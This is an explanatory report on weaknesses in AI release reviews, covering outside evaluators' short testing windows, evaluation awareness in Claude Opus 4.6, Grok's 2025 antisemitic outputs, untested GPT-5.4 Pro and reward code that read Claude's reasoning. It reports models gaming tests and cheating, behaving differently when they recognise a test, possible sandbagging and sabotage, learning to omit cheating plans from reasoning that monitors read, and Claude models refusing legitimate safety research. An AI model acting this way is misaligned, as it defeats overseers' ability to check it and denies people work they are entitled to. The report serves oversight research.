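The cards do cover some of the harm sycophancy can cause. By November 2025, OpenAI's standard checks before release included tests for emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT) and for responses to users showing signs of delusion or mania. In March 2026 the company added tests in which a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model and reacts to its answers. These can reveal a model that responds sensibly at first but gradually gives in to the user, which a fixed set of prompts might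 miss.

OpenAI has also been more open about its updates. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a system card for a change to ChatGPT's default models, reports where results got worse. There is less evidence that OpenAI has kept its promises about volunteers and hands-on testing. The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 Instant cards mention neither, though OpenAI had promised an alpha phase with volunteers only in some cases.

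The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI has kept its most important promise, to let bad behaviour block a launch. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, both in offline tests and in early A/B tests, although the A/B result was statistically weak. OpenAI released the model and said it was investigating. The August 2026 update did worse on the simulated self-harm conversations, and the decline was statistically significant. OpenAI released that too, noting that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in live experiments.

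In August, as in April 2025, OpenAI released a model after a favourable live test and a less favourable result elsewhere. The live evidence was better this time because it measured harmful responses rather than users' approval. The offline conversations were also deliberately difficult, so a decline on them does not necessarily mean more harm in ordinary use.

But A/B tests are poor at detecting changes in rare behaviour. OpenAI warns that such measurements have "wide error bars", because the tests are fairly small and the responses very uncommon. If the old version gives one harmful response in 100,000 and the company examines 200,000 responses from each version, it would expect to find two harmful responses from the old version and three from a new version that was 50% worse. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance. OpenAI said in March, May and August 2026 that it would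 investigate the differences between its offline and live results.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides the clearest example of behaviour becoming grounds for delay. After a security incident involving its agents, the company introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely as a coding agent. Because the tests followed that incident, they are not direct evidence that an overly flattering personality would now stop a launch.

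### Was a quick rollback enough?

OpenAI doesn't defend the April release, but it argues that evaluations will never catch everything and that real use helps it find subtle problems. One could go further and argue that the system worked, because the company noticed the fault within days and could replace the model for everyone, which is impossible with a defective car. A much longer review of every update would also delay improvements, including safety fixes.

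This is a reasonable defence for a fault that merely annoys people, but it is weaker for personal advice, because restoring an old model does not undo a decision someone has already made. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a few days could affect many people. OpenAI caught the fault quickly because it was blatant enough for users to mock. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so it could easily have missed a subtler fault that mainly affected vulnerable people.

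OpenAI may also not have had a sound version to roll back to. It restored a version from late March, known internally as GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe GG as sycophantic too, and say that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Fortune quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. In March, before HH existed, he had received the first strange emails from users captivated by ChatGPT.

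The GPT-5 scores are consistent with this. Months after the rollback, the latest GPT-4o still scored nearly three times as high for sycophancy as the model that replaced it.

The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalised and three died. The reporting cannot establish how many of the crises would have happened without the chatbot, and HH was in use for less than a week. But if earlier versions contributed to the crises, removing HH could not have been an adequate safeguard, because many users went back to a version with a milder form of the same fault until GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August.

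## Outside evaluators with days to test a model

Anthropic's own staff did the one-day review of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI judged GPT-4o by its own tests and its users' ratings. Developers also give some models to outside groups before release, because people with no stake in the product may notice what its makers overlook. These groups tend to receive a model late, and some have said they did not have enough time to settle important questions.

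### Who the outside testers are

Four groups appear repeatedly in the developers' system cards. METR mainly measures what a model can do when it works alone on long software and research tasks, because a model that is good at these might speed up AI research or escape its developer's control. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others have given it access to models and free usage.

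Apollo Research, also independent of the developers, looks for deception and other signs of misalignment. For example, OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.5 system card that Apollo tested the model for sandbagging.

The other two are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models' hacking skills and studies whether models would sabotage safety research. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, has tested models' hacking skills and their ability to help with biological weapons.

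### How long they get

Most of the table below relies on *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list by the blogger miclchen of the testing times that developers and evaluators have published. Claude Opus 4.6 did much of the research for the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so its figures are less certain than those in the original documents. The UK institute's and Apollo's entries for Claude Opus 4.6 come from that model's system card, and the GPT-5.6 Sol entry comes from METR's evaluation (2026).

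Evaluators may spend fewer days testing a model than they have access to it. CAISI, for instance, had access to Claude Opus 4.5 for one week, which included at least two or three days of red-teaming. A dash in the table marks an unknown figure.

| Model and release | Tester | Access | Work | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | – | – |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | – | Earlier snapshot |
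| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | – | Mostly one week | – |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | – | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | – |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Began four weeks before release | Three weeks | First snapshot on 10 July; final version unclear |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Began seven days before release | Under a week | Early snapshot |
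| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Began 4 November | Two weeks | First snapshot on 4 November; final version unclear |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | – | 8 days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | At least 2–3 days of red-teaming | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | – | 3 working days | Early snapshot |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | – | – |
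| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | Began 12 days before release | Preliminary tests only | Two snapshots, the first an early one |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | – | 8 days | Two pre-release snapshots |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | – | – | Final snapshot |

OpenAI and METR may be describing the same period when they give seemingly different figures for o3, since three weeks contain 15 business days. Under the EU's code of practice, 20 business days is appropriate for most such tests, and only GPT-5's testing period came close to that.

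Testing periods have lengthened as well as shortened. Red-teamers began working with snapshots of GPT-4o in early March 2024, about ten weeks before its release. METR had about a week with OpenAI's models in September 2024 and February 2025, then three weeks in mid-2025 and two weeks that November. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6. These are only the cases with a published duration, and miclchen warns that they may not represent the industry.

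Outside testing continued after June 2026, when the table ends. Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5 has sections on the UK institute's cyber and alignment tests. METR's list of evaluations includes one of Claude Opus 5.5, done in partnership with Anthropic and dated 22 September.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave Apollo an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January. That left eight full working days before Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that its testing time was shorter than the gap between the dates.

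In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment. But the model often remarked that it might be in a test, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Both a well-aligned model and a badly aligned one trying to pass would behave well in a test they recognised. Misbehaviour would have been ambiguous too, because a model may act as if nothing matters in a situation it judges to be staged.

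Testers can try to get round this by rewriting their scenarios until the model stops remarking on them, or by comparing runs in which it mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. This work is slow, and the model may still suspect a test without saying so. Apollo judged that it could learn little more about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, so it decided not to give a formal assessment. In a statement written with Anthropic for the system card, it said that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

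Readers can conclude that Apollo, a specialist group, no longer had tests that produced useful evidence about Opus 4.6, and that Anthropic released the model without waiting for better tests. Apollo found nothing egregious, but its work isn't evidence that the model was safe. The model didn't fail Apollo's test either, and Apollo didn't accuse it of hiding anything or Anthropic of obstructing the work.

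*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic buried as a footnote something that should have been a "flashing alarm". The criticism is partly fair, because whatever defeated Apollo's tests could also have weakened Anthropic's. But Anthropic did investigate the problem by repeating its behavioural audit of Opus 4.6 with the model's evaluation awareness suppressed. It concluded that this awareness might modestly reduce the bad behaviour seen in tests, and believed that a much less aware model would have behaved only slightly worse. The experiment requires access to the model's internal activity, which an ordinary API (the connection through which outside software sends a model requests) does not provide.

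The UK institute did reach a conclusion about the same model, after three working days with an early snapshot. It asked the narrower question of whether Opus 4.6 would try to sabotage AI safety research while working inside an AI developer, and found no sabotage on its set of tasks. Such a short test was presumably feasible because the institute had tasks to run, whereas Apollo thought it would have to develop new experiments.

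The institute also found evidence that supports Apollo's caution. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Yet when the institute asked it which of two conversations was a test, it answered correctly 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the older models and 50% for guessing. A model can therefore become better at recognising tests while mentioning them less often, and testers who only count these mentions will think the problem is shrinking.

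It is unclear why Apollo saw the model remark on tests so often when the institute rarely did. The two groups may have used different scenarios or snapshots. The institute cautioned that its own result came from a limited number of scenarios, and that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when confident that nobody would catch it.

More detailed outside criticism came after the release. Anthropic had written a separate report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work, and shared a version with METR (2026) on 11 February, six days after the launch. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about whether Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment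 had missed, and took this as a sign that there might be more. It recommended investigating evaluation awareness, the problem that had stopped Apollo, in more depth.

### What evaluators could not do in the time

METR has repeatedly had trouble finding the upper limit of a model's abilities. Drawing out a model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation, includes improving the scaffold, rewording instructions and removing small obstacles, such as a badly formatted command that stops an otherwise capable agent. If testers do too little of this, a low score on a test of dangerous skills may mean only that they ran out of time.

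In METR's tests, o1-preview and o1-mini showed no more ability than the best public model it had tested, but METR could not confidently say how capable they might be. A little work on the scaffold had raised their scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. With another week, METR might have found that the models were much more capable, or that most of the failures reflected real limits in the models.

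METR received an earlier snapshot of GPT-4.5 one week before the model's release. It considered the model low-risk, but mainly because of its general knowledge of such models rather than its own tests. A reassuring conclusion reached this way adds an expert opinion but little new evidence.

METR had longer to test o3 and o4-mini, but still called the time relatively short. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had tried only simple scaffolds and expected higher scores with more elicitation. In its three weeks with o3, METR did find that the model had a "high propensity" to get round tests to raise its score, even when this clearly went against the user's intentions.

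For GPT-5, METR had about three weeks and better information. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using software to read the model's written reasoning. This helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and revealed many cases of cheating. METR then gave OpenAI a checklist of questions, and the answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading.

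These answers were useful because OpenAI knew how it had trained the model and METR did not, but they also meant that part of an outside assessment depended on the developer's word. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also relied partly on what OpenAI told it about the model's expected abilities, its training and how to get the best from it. METR concluded that further development along existing trends would pose low risk for about six months, but it could not rule out a sudden jump, for example from an algorithmic breakthrough or a much larger training run.

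Access to the model's reasoning can matter as much as extra days of testing. If testers see only final answers, they will struggle to tell a model that cannot do a task from one that deliberately fails it. They may also miss the model's remarks about being tested, which made Apollo distrust its own results.

Testers also lose time when a new snapshot arrives late, because they must either repeat their runs or find a reason to think the old results still apply. Apollo received its second snapshot of Opus 4.6 two days after the first. The UK institute reached its conclusions mainly on one early snapshot and later confirmed that they seemed to hold for the final model.

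### Complaints about shortened testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check the safety of an upcoming major release. TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* links the report to competitive pressure on OpenAI to release models quickly, and says the company denied compromising on safety. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini that month, after METR had worked on them for two or three weeks. METR's longer testing period is consistent with the newspaper's report, which described only some testers.

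Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported similar complaints in July 2026. Some testers said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The article does not name the testers or the models they tested, so readers cannot compare the claim with published testing times. The UK institute had less time with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, which is consistent with the claim, but METR already had only about a week with some models in 2024 and early 2025.

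Axios also reports that researchers often share one connection to the model, with a limit on how much they can use it. This can reduce testing as much as an early deadline would. Suppose a connection allows ten agents to work at once and each run takes four hours. That allows 180 runs over three full days, or 60 for each of three groups sharing the connection equally. A behaviour that appears in one run in a hundred then has a 55% chance of never appearing in one group's runs, compared with 16% if that group had all 180.

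Good tests are also expensive, and more days with the model would not change that. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking test, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

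Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes the short windows, limited connections and expensive tests to companies giving access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. An evaluator who insists on another two weeks may not be given access next time.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much control a developer can keep over what evaluators publish, even when it gives them generous access. OpenAI provided the final snapshot and its raw reasoning, but its communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. METR says it understood this review to be about confidential information and changed none of its conclusions as a result. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information, and for this reason it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

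### The case for brief outside tests

Developers can reply that outside tests are only a small part of a longer review. Anthropic runs most of its evaluations in-house and tests snapshots throughout training, so its staff can start well before an outside group receives a nearly finished model. The main behavioural audit of Opus 4.6 consisted of about 2,400 investigations. Anthropic also examined training data, studied the model's internal activity and drew on trial use by its staff and some customers. The UK institute's three days of testing were in addition to this work.

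OpenAI also bases its release decisions largely on internal evidence. Before the launch of o3 and o4-mini, its Safety Advisory Group reviewed OpenAI's own tests for severe risks. OpenAI reports that the group found neither model had reached the "High" danger threshold in any of the three areas the company tracks. METR's short window would have mattered much more if OpenAI had relied on METR alone for that judgement.

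Developers can also reasonably test some models less. In June 2026, Anthropic used only automated tests to measure Claude Sonnet 5's chemical and biological skills, because the model was less capable overall than others the company had already assessed. Skilled evaluators are scarce, and four weeks of their time would be better spent on a model with new abilities.

However, internal testing is sometimes rushed too. Anthropic says its engineers, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated it, analyse the results and fix problems. A misaligned model could have interfered with its own tests. Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals, but it expects the problem to grow as models improve. Outside evaluators with their own software could provide a useful check if they have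 enough time to run it properly.

Letting outside evaluators start earlier could help without delaying releases. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, shares METR's concern about harm before public release, and Axios reports that some evaluators want third parties to test models during training. Testers would need ongoing access, perhaps by being embedded in the company. A group like Apollo would also have time to build new experiments before it received the final snapshot.

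Brief outside tests can still improve later models. In an earlier audit, the UK institute found that Claude models refused to help with legitimate safety research, and Anthropic built a narrower test to measure this. In the institute's tests, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 refused such work in about 60% of interactions, and Opus 4.6 in 26%. By the time refusals fell, Anthropic had already released the first two models.

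## Releases that differed from what was tested

Outside evaluators often work on a snapshot that isn't quite the model the public receives. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the two snapshots that SecureBio tested differed slightly from the deployed model, and SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the deployed one. But even testers who have the exact weights can miss something, because users never deal with the weights alone. They use a system with several other parts:

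- the system prompt, along with any text that software adds to it, such as the post a chatbot is replying to;
- the tools the model can use, such as a web browser;
- the reasoning budget, which is how much computation the model may spend before it answers;
- the serving software, which sends each request to a server, runs the model there and turns its calculations into text.

A company can change any of these in minutes without retraining the model. A review of the weights does not cover such changes.

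### Grok in July 2025: a retired instruction returns

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that replies publicly to posts on the social network X. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code upstream of the chatbot, according to a company statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update activated deprecated code, which xAI no longer meant to use. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* describes the result as an outdated instruction in the system prompt that led Grok to copy the tone and context of posts on X, so its replies could be extremist when those posts were.

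JNS's *xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic, violent content* reports that Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic and violent messages, some praising Adolf Hitler. Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. This can't be the whole explanation, because Engadget reports that some replies contained Nazi references nobody had asked for. The old instruction may account for these, since Grok could pick up the language of a thread as well as the user's request.

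The faulty update was live for 16 hours, as *Grok's Meltdown* (Ticong, 2025) also reports. xAI paused Grok's replies, removed the old code and restructured the surrounding system. It also began publishing the new system prompt on GitHub. Outsiders can now check it for alarming instructions, but this helps only if the published prompt matches the one the live model receives.

xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. If so, the weights were the same before and after the update, and repeating the model's original tests would have produced the same results. The tests would have needed to go through the updated code.

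Still, the model did write the posts, and one trained to refuse Nazi propaganda whatever its instructions would have done less damage with the same faulty prompt. Reviewers can test for this by deliberately giving a model bad instructions, as Anthropic's red-teamers did with Mythos Preview. A single outdated instruction was apparently enough to change Grok's public behaviour overnight. This may be unusual, since OpenAI has observed that system prompts, though easy to change, have a more limited effect on a model's output than further training does.

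### GPT-5.4 Pro: a stronger setting without its own safety report

On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and a more powerful version, GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* describes Pro as a model for people who want maximum performance on complex tasks. Customers could use it through the API or on the Pro and Enterprise plans, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up*.

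OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) does not mention GPT-5.4 Pro, the strongest version. Twelve days after the release, OpenAI added an appendix with results on biology, hacking and AI research for GPT-5.4 mini, a weaker model. Readers could therefore see safety results for the standard and weaker versions but not for Pro. OpenAI may have tested Pro privately.

OpenAI describes GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro as using the same underlying models as the standard versions, with more parallel computation. GPT-5.4 Pro probably works the same way. Typically, the model in such a system makes several attempts at once, and software combines them or chooses the best. If a model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts, eight independent attempts and a perfect way of recognising a correct answer would raise its success rate to 83%. Real systems gain less because they choose less reliably.

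OpenAI released GPT-5 without repeating most of its safety tests on the Pro setting. It said the base model's results were "strong proxies" for Pro's because the underlying model was the same. It did test Pro on biology, where the base model was close to the "High" danger threshold and parallel computation could raise scores further.

Critics argue that the developer should test the whole system because that is what people use. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI should run its tests for severe risks only on Pro, except where a test involves time pressure. Critics of the GPT-5.4 release added that Pro was probably the best system in the world for some dangerous kinds of work, including biological research, and that the public had no safety results for it. They thought this model was highly unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they worried about the precedent and about outsiders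 losing information they need to track how quickly the risks are growing.

There is a good argument for OpenAI's use of the base model as a proxy. Anyone with access to the base model can ask it the same question many times and have another model pick the best answer, so a developer must already consider what it can do over repeated attempts. The proxy is strongest where the tests account for repeated attempts, as some of OpenAI's did. In the GPT-5.4 Thinking evaluations, the model passed a hacking scenario on a simulated network if it succeeded in any of 16 attempts. But for three of the four biology tests in the later appendix, OpenAI reported the success rate on a single attempt.

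Seven weeks later, OpenAI published some direct evidence about the difference. For GPT-5.5, it said it "generally" treated the base model's results as strong proxies for Pro's, but tested Pro separately where the extra computation might materially change the risk or the safeguards needed. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Pro scored 81.67%, just above the experts' consensus score of 80%. The base model scored below 80% when OpenAI didn't count its refusals as correct answers. On a biochemistry test, the base model scored 1.35 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking, and Pro scored 8.29 points higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking.

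Anyone who relied on the base scores would have underestimated Pro on both tests. But neither result changed OpenAI's classification, because it already treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology. Pro's gain in biochemistry was also well below the 30% rise that OpenAI had set in advance as the trigger for further investigation. OpenAI also already treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in both biology and hacking, so extra ability in GPT-5.4 Pro might not have called for different safeguards unless it approached the next level, "Critical".

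To justify the proxy properly, OpenAI would need to run the same tests on the base and Pro settings over several releases and publish the differences, which it could then use to set a safety margin. For example, if Pro had never added more than ten points to a test and the danger threshold was 80, the company could reasonably skip the Pro test for a base model that scored 60, but not for one that scored 75. OpenAI would need to repeat the comparison if it made a large change to how Pro combined its attempts.

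OpenAI would also need to compare how the two settings behave, because a test of ability doesn't show whether the model will refuse a dangerous request. If a model complies with such a request once in 100 attempts, there is about an 8% chance that it will comply at least once in eight independent attempts. The software that chooses among the eight answers might then pick the compliant one if it selects for helpfulness, or a refusal if it selects for caution, and testing the base model alone can't show which will happen. The question will come up again with GPT-6 Astra, which The Next Web (2026) reported in September would have a Pro version for paying users.

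### Three faults in the servers running Claude

In August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the decline to three overlapping faults in the software and servers that ran its models. The faults made answers less useful, and Anthropic reported no dangerous behaviour as a result. However, tests that cannot detect a loss of quality in the live system could also miss a loss of safety.

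The first fault sent requests to the wrong servers. From 5 August, some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to machines that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming feature that would let the model handle up to a million tokens (pieces of text) at a time. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread work across servers unintentionally sent more short requests to those machines. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

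About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first. On Amazon's service, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misdirected peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%.

Anthropic caused the second fault on 25 August by misconfiguring its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and choosing among the likely ones. The wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. An English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight. Anthropic did not say what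 share of requests was affected.

The third fault was in how the TPU servers found the most probable tokens. They used a fast approximate method, but a bug in the compiler (the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips) sometimes made it return completely wrong results, and it could even discard the most probable token. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a different error, which also hid this one. In late August 2025, they believed they had fixed the cause of that other error and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler bug.

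Anthropic confirmed that the third fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might also have affected Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests, but again did not say what share of requests was affected. Engineers switched to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens and accepted a small loss of efficiency. On 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic declared the problems resolved in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

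### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic already ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. But Anthropic says its evaluations did not capture the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. For example, if a stray character breaks a program, Claude may correct the error before the test scores the result.

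A fault that affects few requests barely changes an average score. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly, but only 60% when requests go to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the expected score falls by 0.16 points, while chance alone typically moves it by more than a point. If 16% are misrouted, the expected fall is 3.2 points, which a tester might notice. But the tester would have to be testing the live system during the few hours when the rate was that high, and Anthropic was not then running its quality evaluations continuously on the systems that served users.

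Complaints were hard to interpret because symptoms differed between models and platforms, and many users had no trouble. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The company had noticed more complaints online, but when they rose sharply on 29 August, it did not immediately connect them to that day's routine change.

The same weaknesses could hide a safety failure. A server that sometimes discarded the most probable token could in principle discard the first word of a refusal and leave the model to continue with something else. Anthropic did not report this happening, but safety tests on correctly working servers could not have ruled it out.

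After these incidents, Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, and continuous quality checks on its live systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

### Which changes should trigger another review

A full review of every software update would be impractical, since a large service changes constantly and some updates are urgent repairs. But a rule that covers only new models would have missed all three cases. It is more sensible to match the tests to the part that has changed:

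| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights, including further training | The full review |
| System prompt, or code that adds text to it | Behaviour in the actual product, with ordinary and hostile inputs |
| New tools or permissions | Dangerous abilities and behaviour when using those tools |
| More reasoning or more parallel attempts | Abilities near a danger threshold, and refusals |
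| Less reasoning, or changes to what the model remembers | Quality and behaviour in long sessions |
| Servers, routing or methods of calculation | Comparison with a copy known to work, followed by continuous live checks |

Every change to the live system should also trigger a short automatic regression test, whether or not anyone thinks the change is important. The test compares the system's answers to a fixed set of prompts before and after the change. Anthropic's engineers thought the update that made the routing fault much worse was routine, and xAI's faulty update changed code outside the model.

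A short test of Grok with the updated code and a few dozen real threads from X, some of them extremist, would probably have caught the behaviour, which was common enough to cause a public scandal within hours. Polite factual questions might have missed it because they would have given Grok no extremist language to copy.

GPT-5.4 Pro differs from the other cases because nobody has shown that it behaved badly. A short test could have compared its refusals with those of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and publishing the results would have answered part of the criticism. Measuring how much Pro would help someone with dangerous biological work would have required the longer tests OpenAI uses for its danger thresholds.

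Claude's three faults would have needed different checks. Software can easily look for Thai characters in answers to English questions. If one answer in 1,000 contained them, a test of 3,000 answers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Scoring answers would have been a poor way to detect the routing fault while it affected only 0.8% of requests, but engineers could have sent short requests in many separate conversations and recorded which servers handled them. The compiler bug was the hardest to catch, because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. A useful test would have had to run under normal load and compare the fast method's choices with those from an exact calculation.

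Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a second group of faults, which shows how much depends on the choice of tests. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt telling the model to keep its answers short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after releasing it and said it would run a broad set of evaluations for every future change to the system prompt.

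Almost any short test would have missed another fault in the same product. In March, Anthropic tried to save computation by deleting the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Code reviews, automated tests and use by staff all missed the bug. To find it, a tester would have had to leave a session for over an hour and then continue working in it. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning also hid the bug in most sessions, even when Anthropic tested the public version. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use exactly the same version as its customers.

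## Errors in the code that scores models

An error in the code that scores a system's runs can lead testers to the wrong conclusion, even if they test exactly the system that the public will use. How much this distorts a release decision depends on whether the error makes the system look safer or less safe than it is.

Scoring code that rejects correct work makes a model look less capable than it is. If the test measures a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers, the developer may then release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs. Scoring code can also accept cheating or incomplete work, which makes the model look more capable than it is. This error encourages caution, but it also records cheating as success.

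Scoring errors during training can do more lasting damage because training on the scores changes the model. If the scoring code uses information it should not have, tests that revealed a behaviour in earlier models may miss it in a model trained on those scores.

### Reward code that could read the model's reasoning

Anthropic generally tries to keep a model's written reasoning from affecting its score in reinforcement learning. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code, which calculates this score, access to the reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes.

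Written reasoning is useful evidence because models often write down what they are about to do. When OpenAI gave a monitor access to a coding agent's reasoning and actions, the monitor was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests that scored the agent's programs.

Rewarding a model partly for its reasoning could teach it to leave out plans to cheat. Suppose a model can't fix a program, so it writes code that prints the answer the test expects. In one attempt it states this plan in its reasoning first, and in another it does the same thing without mentioning it. A scorer given only the program gives both attempts the same score. A scorer that is also given the reasoning may mark down the first, and training then makes the second more common. The model could also avoid the penalty by not cheating, but leaving out a sentence may be easier to learn. People who later read its transcripts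 would find fewer plans to cheat, even if the model cheated as often as before.

In some of the affected episodes, the reasoning went to preference models, which estimate how much people would like a response. Even without checking for cheating, a preference model might give higher scores to reasoning that sounds careful and harmless, whatever the model being scored then does.

The error occurred in three kinds of training task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had already released. Customers had been using Opus 4.6 for two months.

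In April, Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thought it could plausibly have affected the model's ability to keep a secret or to reason without writing the reasoning down. In one experiment, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model solved the problems just as well, so it was probably not hiding information in its choice of words. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model leaves things out of its written reasoning.

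Mythos Preview was more successful at hidden tasks than its predecessors, which was less reassuring. But the model is also much more capable overall, so this result alone can't show that the error was responsible.

By August, Anthropic knew more, and the news was worse. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company's new estimates of how much training used exposed reasoning:

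| Model | Share of training episodes |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

Mowshowitz describes these figures as lower bounds. The figure for Mythos Preview is below the April estimate of 8%, possibly because the two estimates count different things. He also reports that Anthropic now believes the exposure made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor through its reasoning, though the company sees no sign that the reasoning became less faithful.

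Anthropic had believed it had removed almost every source of exposure, but it then found more. The problem affected, in different forms, models the company released from February to June 2026. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out two months after the first disclosure.

Anthropic caught another training error before it reached a finished model. It had trained an early version of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on examples in which a model misbehaves and then admits it. The model should have learned only the admission, but a bug also trained it to misbehave. That version did worse on tests of harmlessness and sycophancy, and Anthropic restarted the training from a point before the error. Exposing a model's reasoning to the code that scores it is harder to detect from test results, because the error can improve them. The model may write less about its bad behaviour, and a monitor then has less to flag.

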